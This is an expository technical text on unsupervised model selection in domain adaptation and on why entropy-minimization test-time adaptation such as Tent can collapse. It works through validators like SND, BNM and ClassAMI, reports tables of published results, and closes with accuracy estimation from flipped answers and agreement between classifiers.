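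SND can be higher for a network that makes mistakes than for one that makes none. Suppose a network correctly classifies 1,000 webcam pictures, 100 from each of ten classes, with full confidence. Each picture then has 99 neighbours with similarity 1 and 900 other pictures with similarity 0. Since $e^{1/0.05}$ is about 490 million, the neighbours receive practically all the weight, and SND is $\log 99\approx 4.60$. If the network labels every dog a cat, SND rises to 4.73. If it labels every picture a cat, SND reaches its maximum, $\log 999\approx 6.91$.

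The perfect classifier has the lowest possible SND for a fully confident classifier in this example, because the score rises as the ten groups become less equal in size. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability on every picture also scores 6.91, since its predictions are identical too. SND can therefore pick out good models only if the candidates differ mainly in how tightly their predictions group, and few of them merge classes or give the same output for every picture.

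Saito and colleagues warn about constant outputs and suggest checking that the model still fits the source data. An experiment in their appendix shows that this check can fail. They trained networks to classify source pictures correctly while putting every target picture into one class. These networks had much higher SND than the unadapted network and no loss of source accuracy. The unadapted network did not come out as the better model on any of the scores they tested, including entropy and source error. They suggest comparing plots of the features before and after adaptation, and leave the problem to future work.

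### A million checkpoints

Musgrave and colleagues tested SND in a much wider search and found it the least reliable validator of all. They used 31 adaptation tasks and 35 variants of their validators. Their weighted rank correlation gives checkpoint $i$ the weight

$$w_i=\max\big(r_i^{\text{score}},\,r_i^{\text{accuracy}}\big)^2,$$

where each $r_i$ is the checkpoint's rank divided by the highest rank. A checkpoint at the top of either ranking has a weight of 1, while one halfway up both has a weight of 0.25.

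They introduced two successful validators, BNM and ClassAMI. BNM (batch nuclear-norm maximization) is the sum of the singular values of the matrix of predicted probabilities, which has one row per picture. The sum is large when individual predictions are confident and together cover many classes. For the 1,000 webcam pictures, it is 100 for the perfect classifier, 31.6 for the classifier that always answers "cat" and 10 for the undecided one. BNM therefore penalizes the kind of collapse that entropy and SND reward. It cannot detect errors that keep the predictions confident and balanced, so an otherwise perfect network that swaps cats and dogs also scores 100.

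ClassAMI groups the pictures into clusters by their features and measures how well these clusters match the classes that the network predicts. On the 18 tasks from the Office31 and OfficeHome datasets, the weighted correlations with target accuracy, multiplied by 100, were:

| Validator | Mean correlation | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out source pictures | 86.7 | 73.7 to 96.4 |
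| ClassAMI, source and target pictures | 75.9 | 64.8 to 89.5 |
| BNM, target pictures | 57.0 | 40.0 to 70.7 |
| Entropy, target pictures | 44.4 | 8.3 to 57.6 |
| SND, predictions with $\tau=0.05$ | −81.3 | −88.3 to −47.1 |

The SND row uses the configuration that Saito and colleagues recommend. The other eight variants averaged −74.6 or worse, so the models with the highest SND were usually among the least accurate.

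These figures depend on which data a validator uses and on the dataset. When Musgrave and colleagues computed ClassAMI on target pictures alone, its mean correlation fell from 75.9 to −21.3. On DomainNet126, a dataset of 126 classes in four styles, BNM on target pictures had a mean correlation of 82.6, compared with 75.5 for source accuracy, which reverses their order in the figures above.

Musgrave and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost through imperfect selection. For each adaptation method, they used the validator with the highest average correlation for that method. They then took the five training runs with the best validator scores and averaged the accuracy of the selected checkpoints. This accuracy was 1.7 to 6.3 points lower than with oracle selection. The loss would probably be larger in practice, because they needed target labels to learn which validator suited each method.

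The averages also leave out a task with severe failures, which adapts a digit classifier from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to a version with altered images. The source-only model was 57.6% accurate. Information maximization, which trains for predictions that are confident on each image and varied across images, reached 63.2% with oracle selection but only 22.0% with selection by ClassAMI. Models trained to maximize BNM fell to 24.8% under the same validator. Musgrave and colleagues treat the task as an outlier, partly because it uses a much smaller network. These results show that a search can do serious damage, but one task is little evidence of how often this happens.

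Even source accuracy, the validator with the highest mean correlation, sometimes selected bad models. Musgrave and colleagues used it to select models trained with MCD, a method based on disagreement between two classifiers, on the task of adapting from webcam pictures to Amazon product images. Its weighted correlation with target accuracy was 85.4, yet the selected models averaged 45.4% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for the source-only model. This is a real case of the problem described earlier, in which a validator ranks most models correctly but gives its highest scores to bad ones.

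On DomainNet126, selecting by source accuracy was less harmful. For six of the ten adaptation methods, it gave almost exactly the source-only model's accuracy on all 12 tasks. Musgrave and colleagues explain that source accuracy wrongly ranks the unadapted model first. The search therefore missed the gains from adaptation. For DANN, for example, oracle selection would have raised average accuracy from 50.3% to 57.2%.

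### Why the two studies disagree about SND

The two studies got opposite results for SND even though both used CDAN on the photograph-to-art task in OfficeHome and computed SND from predictions with a temperature of 0.05. Saito and colleagues used SND to select a model with 70.8% accuracy from candidates ranging from 58.7% to 71.1%. Musgrave and colleagues found a weighted correlation of −73.3 between SND and accuracy.

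The most likely explanation is that the searches covered different kinds of models, though neither paper tests this directly. Saito and colleagues varied one hyperparameter around its usual value. For CDAN, they set the weight of the adaptation loss to between 0.1 and 1.5 times that of the source loss, which penalises errors on labelled source images. Musgrave and colleagues drew both weights at random between 0 and 1. If the two draws are independent, the adaptation loss has more than 1.5 times the weight of the source loss in about a third of runs, and more than ten times the weight in about one run in 20. They also varied the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.1 and the MCC temperature from 0.2 to 5, compared with a temperature range of 1.5 to 3.5 in Saito and colleagues' search.

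When the source loss has little weight, a network can forget the source classes or merge them. A very high learning rate can also destroy what the network has learned. Both can produce nearly constant outputs, which SND scores highly. Saito and colleagues state that, for SND, they assume a classifier well trained on source data. The wider search would often have violated this assumption.

The results for source accuracy fit this explanation. In the small searches, source accuracy was only a moderately good guide, probably because every candidate still classified the source well. In the wide search, it was the best validator on Office31 and OfficeHome, as one would expect if many of the bad candidates had stopped working on both domains.

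*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) compared 15 validators. Its baseline used ten source-only models for each task, trained with learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.1, with checkpoints saved during training. Across 21 pairs of domains, the checkpoints with the highest SND averaged 32.5% accuracy, compared with 63.5% for those with the highest source accuracy. These models had received no adaptation training, so adaptation cannot have caused SND's failure. Some of the checkpoints had probably learned too little, or been damaged by a high learning rate, and gave similar predictions for every picture.

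This evidence is not fully independent, because Ericsson and colleagues extended an earlier benchmark by Musgrave's group. Differences in network design or training code might also contribute. Recomputing the SND correlations on the million checkpoints after removing those with poor source accuracy would test the explanation directly. If it is right, most of the negative correlation should disappear.

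A validator can therefore do well on a carefully chosen grid and fail in an automated search, even if the formula and the task stay the same. A wider range of settings can expose new kinds of failure even if the number of candidates doesn't increase.

### Choosing models by the loss that trained them

Several validators, including entropy and BNM, began as training losses that adaptation methods optimize on target data. A developer could train models on one of these losses and then use the same loss to choose among them. If lowering the loss sometimes reduces accuracy, choosing the run with the lowest loss favours the settings that lowered it most. Selection then optimizes the same quantity as training and adds no independent evidence, so a score would probably be less reliable among models trained on it.

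At first sight, the results for BNM support this. In the experiments of Musgrave and colleagues, its mean correlation with accuracy was 92.4 among models trained with ATDOC, a pseudo-labelling method, but only 43.2 among models trained to maximize BNM itself. The full comparison is less clear:

| Training method | BNM score | Entropy | Source accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATDOC | 92.4 | 68.4 | 89.5 |
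| MCD | 66.9 | 46.8 | 89.9 |
| Information maximization | 48.6 | 34.9 | 86.0 |
| GVB | 46.7 | 40.9 | 87.7 |
| MCC | 44.9 | 43.6 | 86.7 |
| CDAN | 43.6 | 37.3 | 85.6 |
| BNM | 43.2 | 39.6 | 87.2 |
| DANN | 41.9 | 33.9 | 84.2 |
| MMD | 40.3 | 35.8 | 87.9 |
| BSP | 38.1 | 31.3 | 86.6 |

(These are mean weighted correlations on the 18 Office31 and OfficeHome tasks, with BNM and entropy computed on target pictures. GVB is another adversarial method, MMD reduces a measure of the distance between source and target features, and BSP adds a penalty on the largest singular values of the features.)

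The BNM score was even less reliable for DANN, MMD and BSP, none of which trains on it. Eight of the ten methods have correlations between 38 and 49, and models trained on BNM are in the middle of that group. The other two, ATDOC and MCD, also have the two highest correlations for entropy. The gap between 92.4 and 43.2 therefore cannot be attributed to training on the score, since the methods differ in many other ways. A cleaner test would keep the method fixed and compare runs with low and high weights on the BNM loss.

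Ericsson and colleagues trained models with six adaptation methods, using ten random settings and 20 checkpoints per run, and measured accuracy on target pictures kept out of both training and selection. When they used BNM to choose among models trained on BNM, the selected model was 4.2 points less accurate than the best one. When they used BNM to choose among models trained with the other five methods, the gap was between 3.9 and 8.0 points, so reusing the training loss for selection caused no visible extra loss of accuracy here.

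Results were slightly different for the feature distance that MMD minimizes. Selecting among MMD models by that distance lost 20.8 points, while selecting among models from each of the other five methods lost between 16.7 and 19.8. The loss was largest for MMD, where training and selection used the same quantity, but only by one point, and the distance was a very poor validator for every method. Six methods are too few to tell whether this small difference is related to using the distance for both training and selection.

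Both comparisons come from unsupervised domain adaptation, where the training loss also includes errors on labelled source images. This limits how far training can optimize the target score alone. Test-time adaptation often has no such limit. Ericsson and colleagues examined Tent, a method by Wang and colleagues that minimizes entropy on each batch of target images. They reset the network after each batch and used the same batch for training and selection.

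Selection by entropy worked well on CIFAR10-C, a set of small photographs with artificial damage. The chosen Tent models were 83.2% accurate, compared with 84.8% for the best available and 70.6% for the source-only model. On OfficeHome, the same procedure gave an accuracy of 2.4%, compared with 57.0% for the source-only model and about 1.5% for random guessing among the 65 classes.

This is the clearest failure of a reused training loss in these studies, but reuse may not be the only cause. Two validators that measure how cleanly features cluster did about as badly on the same Tent models, selecting ones with accuracies of 2.3% and 3.6%. Entropy also failed for AAD, which adapts a trained network without access to the source data and which Ericsson and colleagues classify as a clustering method. Across 12 OfficeHome tasks, the AAD models selected by entropy had an average accuracy of 4.8%,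 which means accuracy was below 29% on at least 11 of them. The search therefore usually failed, even though it compared only about 200 adapted checkpoints per task.

### Keeping the unadapted model as a candidate

Including the source-only model among the candidates did not prevent such losses in the AAD experiment by Ericsson and colleagues. A good validator would select that model whenever adaptation had failed, but selection by entropy still returned nearly useless models. Including it also made no difference for Tent on OfficeHome, where accuracy stayed at 2.4%.

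Tent trains a model by lowering its entropy on the batch, so the adapted model almost always has lower entropy than the model it started from. If the developer then selects by entropy on the same batch, the unadapted model will almost never be chosen, however much adaptation has reduced accuracy.

Four other validators, which measure how well clusters match predictions, gave mixed results. With the source-only model included, all four selected Tent models with 55.9% accuracy, slightly below the source-only model's 57.0%. For SHOT, which combines information maximization with pseudo-labels, they selected models with only 9% to 12% accuracy, although the best candidates reached 60.2%.

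Closely related scores can select models with very different accuracy. Two of those four, the adjusted Rand index and the V-measure, are standard ways to compare one grouping of items with another. In the AAD experiment, selecting with the V-measure gave an average accuracy of 60.2%, while selecting with the adjusted Rand index gave 1.6%. The rank correlations were also little help in predicting which scores would select well. Averaged over the three source-free methods, the V-measure selected the most accurate models, at 61.3%, although its weighted correlation with accuracy was only 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

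Ericsson and colleagues tried only ten settings per method to limit computation. They expect that more settings would slightly raise the best accuracy available, but would not guarantee that a given validator chose a better checkpoint. For Tent on OfficeHome, even oracle selection among the adapted models gave only 49.3% accuracy, so no search over those settings could have matched the 57.0% of the network Tent started from.

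## Entropy minimization: early gains and later collapse

Lowering entropy often improves a network at first, but whether the improvement lasts depends on the distribution shift, the network's predictions before adaptation and the number of updates. With the same update rule, Tent raised accuracy on artificially corrupted photographs but lowered it on OfficeHome.

### One update of Tent

Tent needs a trained network and a stream of unlabelled target pictures. The pictures arrive in batches of 64 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 128 for smaller datasets. Wang and colleagues adapt only the network's normalization layers, which standardize each channel (one of the parallel features that a layer computes) and then rescale it:

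$$\bar x=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad x'=\gamma\bar x+\beta .$$

An ordinary network uses the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ stored during training on source data. Tent instead computes both from the current batch. It adjusts the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ by gradient descent, starting from their trained values. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. All other parameters stay fixed, including those of the final layer, which turns features into class scores.

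For each batch, the network outputs class probabilities for every picture, and the user receives these predictions. Tent then averages the entropy of the predictions over the batch, computes the gradient of that average with respect to every $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and moves these parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the average. The new values take effect from the next batch. The updates use no labels or source pictures, and there is no stopping rule, so they continue as long as pictures arrive.

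Only the gradient step uses entropy, so Wang and colleagues also tested a version that recomputes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ but learns nothing:

| Test | Unadapted | New statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C, highest severity | 59.2% | 82.7% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR100-C, highest severity | 32.8% | 57.4% | 62.7% |
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 81.8% | 84.3% | 90.0% |

(Accuracies are converted from the paper's error rates.) The new statistics produced most of the gain on the damaged photographs, while lowering entropy produced most of it on the digits. Making ten passes over the digit data instead of one raised accuracy further, to 91.8%. On the harder reverse shift, from handwritten digits to house numbers, Tent lowered accuracy from the unadapted network's 28.7% to 20.2%.

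On ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet photographs at five severities, Tent reached 56.0% accuracy, a record at the time. It is now mainly a baseline for newer methods. *CAMA* (Kang and Guo, 2026) tested it on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, using ImageNet-C at the highest severity. Accuracy was 24.5% without adaptation, 25.2% with Tent, and 34.9% with the paper's own method.

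### What the gradient does to one prediction

Let $z_i$ be the network's raw score, or logit, for class $i$, so that $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Raising one logit changes every probability:

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_i}=p_j\big(\mathbf 1[i=j]-p_i\big).$$

Substituting this into the derivative of $H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$ gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i}=-\sum_j(\log p_j+1)\,p_j\big(\mathbf 1[i=j]-p_i\big)=-p_i(\log p_i+H).$$

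Gradient descent on the prediction entropy $H$ changes each logit in proportion to $p_i(\log p_i+H)$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of class $i$. A logit therefore rises if its class has a probability above $e^{-H}$ and falls if the probability is lower.

For $p=(0.6,0.3,0.1)$, the entropy is about 0.90 and the dividing line is $e^{-0.90}\approx 0.41$. The three logits change in proportion to $+0.232$, $-0.092$ and $-0.140$. Adding these amounts to the logits changes the probabilities to about $(0.68,0.24,0.08)$ and lowers the entropy to 0.81.

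This calculation does not use the correct label. The step helps if the first class is correct, but if the second is correct, the usual training loss, $-\log p_2$, rises from 1.20 to 1.41 while the entropy falls.

The size of the step also depends on confidence. With two classes, let $z$ be the difference between their logits and $p$ the probability of the first. Descent changes $z$ at a rate proportional to $z\,p(1-p)$. This is zero when the network gives both classes equal probability, largest at a confidence of about 82%, and close to zero when the network is nearly certain. Pictures that the network classifies fairly confidently therefore influence training most, whether the classification is right or wrong.

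Under domain shift, the correct class can score far below the predicted one. In *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how far each image's features lay from the final layer's weights for each class. For misclassified images, the features lay much further from the correct class's weights than from the predicted class's. Part of this gap is expected, since the network classifies an image by comparing its features with those weights. But the gap widened as the images became more corrupted, which makes the correct class less likely to recover when entropy minimization favours the highest-scoring class.

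### When a whole batch shares its top class

Low entropy forces one class to have a high probability. Since no class is likelier than the top one, $\log p_k\le\log\max_j p_j$ for every $k$, and averaging over the classes gives

$$H\ge-\log\max_j p_j,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \max_j p_j\ge e^{-H}.$$

For one picture this is harmless, since a good classifier is also confident. Kang and Guo apply it to a batch in which every picture has the same top class, $k^*$. Let $\bar p_{k^*}$ be the average probability of that class over the $B$ pictures in the batch, $H_i$ the entropy for picture $i$, and $\mathcal L$ the average entropy that Tent minimizes. Then

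$$\bar p_{k^*}\ge\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}e^{-H_i}\ge e^{-\mathcal L},$$

where the second step uses the convexity of the exponential function (Jensen's inequality). An average entropy of 0.5 gives the shared class at least 61% of the batch's probability, and an entropy of 0.01 gives it at least 99%. Driving the entropy to zero therefore drives the whole batch onto that class.

Kang and Guo also prove that a descent step taken directly on each picture's logits raises the top logit by more than any lower one, so the shared class remains the top prediction. Tent instead changes scales and shifts that all the pictures share, so its updates could still change the predicted class for some pictures.

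They attribute the shared top class to compression, meaning that damage to the images makes their features more alike. On CIFAR10-C pictures with heavy Gaussian noise, the average cosine similarity between the CLIP features of two pictures was 0.92, compared with 0.79 for clean pictures. If all features lie close enough to one direction, every picture gets the same top class. However, the networks had not reached that state before adaptation. On the kinds of damage where Tent later collapsed, the unadapted CLIP network was 43.7% accurate, whereas a network that gave every picture the same answer would be 10% accurate, because the ten classes are equally common. The bound therefore describes the last stage of collapse better than its beginning.

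Kang and Guo tested seven networks of this image-and-text type and counted Tent as collapsed when it assigned more than half the pictures to one class. It collapsed on six of them. The figures below are averages over the kinds of CIFAR10-C damage where that happened:

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy with Tent | Share of pictures in the largest predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 43.7% | 23.1% | 80.1% |
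| SigLIP | 40.6% | 26.4% | 76.9% |
| EVA-CLIP | 73.8% | 44.2% | 60.7% |
| ConvNeXt-CLIP | 58.8% | 31.4% | 72.8% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 35.1% | 12.1% | 95.8% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 42.5% | 13.0% | 94.6% |

An average over all the damage types can hide these failures. For CLIP ViT-B/16, Tent raised average accuracy on CIFAR10-C from 61.2% to 62.0%, but accuracy on noise fell from 44.7% to 24.0% while accuracy on weather effects rose from 76.5% to 84.8%. Kang and Guo used published settings for Tent and did not tune it for each network, so a lower learning rate might have delayed some of the collapses.

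### Ways to lower entropy without becoming more accurate

*ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) identifies two shortcuts. The simpler one is to make all the logits larger. If the class probabilities are $(0.6,0.3,0.1)$, doubling the logits gives $(0.78,0.20,0.02)$, with an entropy of 0.59. Multiplying the original logits by five gives an entropy of 0.14. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the answers and accuracy stay the same. This is a clear case of what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart, because training changes the proxy without affecting the goal.

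The second shortcut is to move every picture's logits in the same direction, which does change the answers. Chen and colleagues measure this by dividing the length of the average logit vector by the typical length of one picture's vector. The ratio is 1 if all pictures have identical logits and near 0 if their logits point in different directions and cancel. When they ran Tent on ImageNet-C pictures with the heaviest artificial snow, logit length grew rapidly, the ratio rose and the network collapsed.

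The evidence on logit growth is mixed. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Entropy Enigma* that logit growth is not how most test-time adaptation fails, because the final layer stays fixed. But larger scales in the earlier normalization layers can lengthen the feature vectors, so even a fixed final layer can produce larger logits. Chen and colleagues measured logit growth under Tent, but their measurements do not show that it causes the loss of accuracy, and rescaling the logits alone could not reduce accuracy.

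A dominant class is more likely to emerge if the network already favours one. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, compared the share of images assigned to each class before and after entropy minimization in four cases. Two used microscope images of breast tissue, with a network trained on one hospital's images and tested on another's, and two used ImageNet-C.

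| Target data | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal tissue | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal tissue | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Before adaptation, the network labelled only 15.0% of the images from hospital 5 as tumours, although 50.4% were, so it found at most 30% of the tumours. After adaptation it found none. The network tested on foggy photographs labelled a quarter of them as geysers even before adaptation, perhaps because fog looks like steam.

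Nielen and colleagues explain this through the network's features. A shift can push one class's features across the boundary into another class's region, and Tent cannot move the boundary because the final layer is fixed. Pictures with similar features receive similar gradients, so training tightens the merged group instead of separating it. More of the doubtful pictures then move to the favoured class, so each update starts from a stronger imbalance.

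They call the initial imbalance the root cause of collapse, and the two failures fit this claim. But an initial bias does not always grow. At hospital 4 the network also favoured normal tissue at first, and entropy minimization nearly removed the imbalance.

A small two-class example suggests one reason. Let $z$ be the logit for "normal" minus the logit for "tumour", and let training change only a shift added to every picture's $z$. Suppose 85 of 100 pictures start at $z=1$ and 15 at $z=-1$, so the network is 73% confident in every answer. The 85 outweigh the 15, so the shift grows in favour of "normal". This brings the 15 closer to the boundary, where they have less influence on the gradient. Once the shift passes 1, the network classifies every picture as normal, and all 100 increase the shift further.

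If the groups start instead at $z=3$ and $z=-3$, where confidence is 95%, the shift grows at first but stops at about 1.9, with the 15 still labelled as tumours. It stops because the majority's gradient shrinks as the majority approaches certainty, while the minority's gradient grows as the minority becomes less certain. In this example, an 85-to-15 imbalance leads to collapse only if the network is also unsure of its answers.

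The collapse also depends on both groups sharing one parameter. If each group had its own shift, the model would only become more confident in its existing answers. Wang and colleagues shared parameters across pictures to guard against the single-picture shortcut, but here that sharing moves the minority across the boundary.

### Accuracy over a long run

Wang and colleagues mostly tested Tent over one pass through a dataset. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) ran it for much longer. They built a benchmark in which one kind of damage gradually fades into another, so that fog might turn to rain. Each run has 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 updates at 64 images each. They continually adjusted the severity to hold the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50, a standard image network, at about 34%, 17% or 2%, with nine runs at each level. They also used an older test of 750,000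 images, which presents the 15 kinds of ImageNet-C damage one after another.

| Method | Older test | Easy runs | Medium runs | Hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

Tent and "new statistics only" both recompute the mean and standard deviation for every batch, but only Tent also takes gradient steps to lower entropy, so comparing them isolates the effect of those steps. On the easy runs, the gradient steps turned a gain of 8.5 points over the unadapted network into a loss of 30.2 points. These are averages over whole runs, so they include any early period in which Tent helped.

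ETA minimizes entropy but skips uncertain images and those whose predictions resemble earlier ones. On the older test it looked stable and was well ahead of the other methods compared. On the medium and hard runs of the longer benchmark, it did worse than Tent. That benchmark also changes the corruption more gradually, but its length is probably why the failure appeared there and not on the older test.

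On types of image corruption held out for tuning, ETA reached its highest accuracy after about 12,500 images (about 200 updates). Accuracy then fell more slowly than it had risen, so a developer who measured ETA only over its first few hundred updates would see almost all of the gain and little of the later decline.

Press and colleagues reproduced this rise and fall in a model with two adjustable numbers. The data are two clouds of points in a plane, one for each class. The shifted data are slightly rotated and have extra noise, mostly at right angles to the line between the clouds. The network standardizes the two coordinates, multiplies each by an adjustable scale, and applies a fixed linear classifier. The line between the clouds and the main direction of the noise are both diagonal to the coordinate axes, so changing the scales turns the direction in which the classifier separates the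 points.

When the noise has a variance of 4 in its main direction, entropy minimization finds a direction that separates the classes well and stays there. With a variance of 25, it passes through a good direction and keeps turning towards the noise. The noise spreads the points widely, so a classifier that splits them along the noise direction can place most points far from its boundary. Its predictions are then confident but only weakly related to the class.

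The classifier still assigns about half of the points to each class in this failure, because the points are centred and it has no adjustable offset. Checking the predicted class shares would therefore miss the failure. Press and colleagues would still call it collapse, since they apply the term to any model whose accuracy falls below that of the unadapted network.

Their simple model also predicts that the adjustable weights keep growing. They found this growth in ResNet-50 too, but it became visible only after accuracy had collapsed, so weight size would have been a late warning. They conclude that restraining the weights is not enough to prevent collapse.

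### Tighter clusters that drift away from the source

*The Entropy Enigma*, by some of the same researchers, tracked how a ResNet-50's features changed over 50,000 Tent updates. The study used ImageNet-C and two similar collections of damaged photographs, restricted to 16 broad classes. Press and colleagues grouped these pictures into 16 clusters by their features and computed two measures. The silhouette score compares how close each picture is to its own cluster with how close it is to the others, so a high score means tight, well-separated clusters. The "shift distance" is the average distance between cluster centres and the average features of clean ImageNet classes, with each cluster paired with one class so that the total distance is as small as possible.

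Each run had two phases, divided at its point of highest accuracy. The silhouette score rose in both phases in more than 98% of cases. In the first phase, larger increases in the score went with larger gains in accuracy (correlation 0.70), while the shift distance changed little and sometimes fell. In the second phase, the shift distance grew, and larger increases in it went with larger losses of accuracy (correlation $-0.79$).

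The paper describes this as target features lying close to the source features at first and moving away later. The measurements support the later drift more strongly than any initial movement toward the source features. They also show why entropy is a poor guide to when to stop. Training tightens the clusters both before and after accuracy peaks, and tight clusters allow confident predictions wherever they lie. The distance from the source features distinguishes the two phases, but computing it requires source data, which Tent does not have.

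Another experiment in the study tested whether entropy minimization works by reinforcing predictions that are already right. Press and colleagues adapted a network to ImageNet-C images with medium Gaussian noise and measured its accuracy on other images with the same noise. Training on all the images raised accuracy by 12.38 points. When they removed the 45% of training images that the network had initially classified correctly, accuracy still rose by 10.50 points. When they removed every image whose correct class was among the network's top ten guesses, it rose by 7.88 points.

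Reinforcing correct answers therefore cannot explain most of the early gain. Raising the logit of a wrong class makes that prediction worse, but it also changes scales and shifts that affect all the other pictures. Press and colleagues attribute the gain to adaptation clustering similar pictures more tightly, which helps as long as the clusters stay near the right source classes.

This account and that of Nielen and colleagues cover different parts of the problem. Clusters that drift away over thousands of updates can explain why a network fails after first improving, while clusters that have merged before the first update can explain why some shifts lead to collapse so readily. The accounts would conflict only if every long run that failed had begun with a strong imbalance, and the two-dimensional model shows that a run can fail without one.

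### When entropy minimization stays stable

Tent fails on long ImageNet runs, but not on every dataset. In the 2023 study, Press and colleagues ran it on CIFAR10-C for 100 million images without a collapse, which they took as a reason to test on data at the scale of ImageNet. The number of classes cannot be the whole explanation, since Kang and Guo saw CLIP collapse on noisy CIFAR10-C images within a single stream. Even with the same classes and the same corruption, whether a collapse occurs can depend on the network.

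High initial accuracy does not guarantee that a network will avoid collapse either. EVA-CLIP started at 73.8% accuracy on the types of image corruption where it later collapsed. MetaCLIP, the only one of the seven networks that did not collapse under Tent, started at 75.9% across all CIFAR10-C corruptions and rose to 84.5%. MetaCLIP differs from CLIP mainly in how its makers selected the training data.

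Small batches make adaptation less stable. In *REALM*, Seto, Theobald and colleagues (2023) updated a network after every image, using CIFAR-10 images with heavy Gaussian noise. Tent soon gave every image the same label, and so did MEMO, a related method that minimizes the entropy of predictions averaged over altered copies of an image. Seto and colleagues attribute the collapse to images early in the stream whose predictions had high entropy. With a batch of one, no other image can offset a bad gradient.

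The clearest warning sign before adaptation is a predicted class share far from the true one. Sometimes a developer can recognize this without labels, as when a model labels a quarter of a varied photo collection as geysers. At hospital 5, however, the model's prediction that 85% of the tissue was normal could have been correct, since many hospitals see far more normal tissue than tumours. The imbalance was evidence of a problem only because the researchers knew that the dataset was balanced.

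Stability in a short run is weak evidence that a longer run will be stable. Nielen and colleagues report stable results for hospital 4 and moderate Gaussian noise, but ETA also looked stable over 750,000 images.

### Estimating accuracy from the answers that change

*The Entropy Enigma* also uses entropy minimization to estimate how accurate the original network was. If the network classifies a dataset well, its features already form tight clusters, so adaptation should change few answers. Adaptation has to rearrange the features more when the network classifies the dataset badly, so it should change many answers.

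The method records the unadapted network's answers to 1,000 pictures. It then adapts the network for 1,000 updates with the 2023 study's method, which is ETA with regular resets to the original weights, and records the answers again. Changes count for more if the network was initially confident:

$$\text{WF}=\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\mathbf 1[\text{answer } i \text{ changed}]\;c_i ,$$

where WF stands for weighted flips and $c_i$ is the picture's rank in initial confidence, scaled from 0 to 1. Press and colleagues fitted a curve to labelled ImageNet data, both clean and damaged in known ways:

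$$\text{estimated accuracy}=0.00036\,\text{WF}^2-0.32\,\text{WF}+75.66 .$$

If no answers change, the estimate is 75.7%. If 250 change and their average confidence rank is 0.4, then WF is 100 and the estimate is 47.3%.

Across 23 datasets, the estimates differed from the true accuracy by 5.75 percentage points on average. The average error was 8.17 points for the best competing method, 11.81 for the confidence threshold of Garg and colleagues, and 26.02 for the network's mean confidence. The threshold method's average depends heavily on one dataset of deliberately disguised images, where its error was 99.9 points. Without each method's worst dataset, the average error is 5.03 points for the estimates and 7.81 for the threshold method.

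Weighted flips did worse than their closest competitor on ImageNet-C, with an error of 4.79 points compared with 2.23. Their largest error, 21.6 points, came on photographs that researchers had chosen because networks misclassify them. The method also needs labelled data to fit its curve, and it cannot detect mistakes that adaptation leaves unchanged.

The method avoids the usual danger of training on entropy because it does not rely on the adapted network being accurate. It uses adaptation to test the original network, and nobody selects or trains a model to have few flips, meaning answers that change under adaptation. Doing so would favour networks whose answers hardly change, including the classifier that always answers "cat", which would have no flips.

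## Agreement between classifiers as a target

Weighted flips compare a network with an adapted copy of itself. Agreement more often compares two separately trained networks, $f$ and $g$, and with $y$ for the correct label it splits into two parts:

$$\text{agreement}(f,g)=\Pr(f=g=y)+\Pr(f=g\neq y).$$

The rate at which two networks agree is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both make the same mistake. Without labels, a developer can measure only the sum.

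Suppose two networks sort webcam pictures into ten classes with 80% accuracy each. If they err independently and spread their mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes, they make the same mistake on only $0.2\times0.2/9\approx0.4\%$ of pictures. Their agreement can then rise in two ways:

| Networks | Accuracy of each | Both right | Same mistake | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 64.0% | 0.4% | 64.4% |
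| More accurate, independent mistakes | 90% | 81.0% | 0.1% | 81.1% |
| Less accurate, shared mistakes | 70% | 65.0% | 16.1% | 81.1% |

Low agreement is still informative because disagreement can be at most twice the average error. If two classifiers disagree on 30% of inputs, their average error is at least 15%. High agreement does not guarantee any minimum accuracy.

### When disagreement equals error

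Jiang and colleagues proved that the disagreement rate between two models trained by the same procedure equals their test error, on average over training runs, if the ensemble of possible runs is calibrated. Calibration means, for example, that 80% of the pictures that 80% of runs call a cat are cats.

With two classes, we can prove that the disagreement rate equals the average error by grouping pictures by the share $q$ of runs that call them a cat rather than a dog. Two random runs disagree on a picture in a given group with probability $2q(1-q)$. By calibration, a share $q$ of the pictures in that group are cats, which a random run mislabels with probability $1-q$. The rest are dogs, which it mislabels with probability $q$. The average error in the group is therefore also $2q(1-q)$, or 32% when $q=0.8$. Since the two rates are equal for every $q$, they are equal over the whole dataset.

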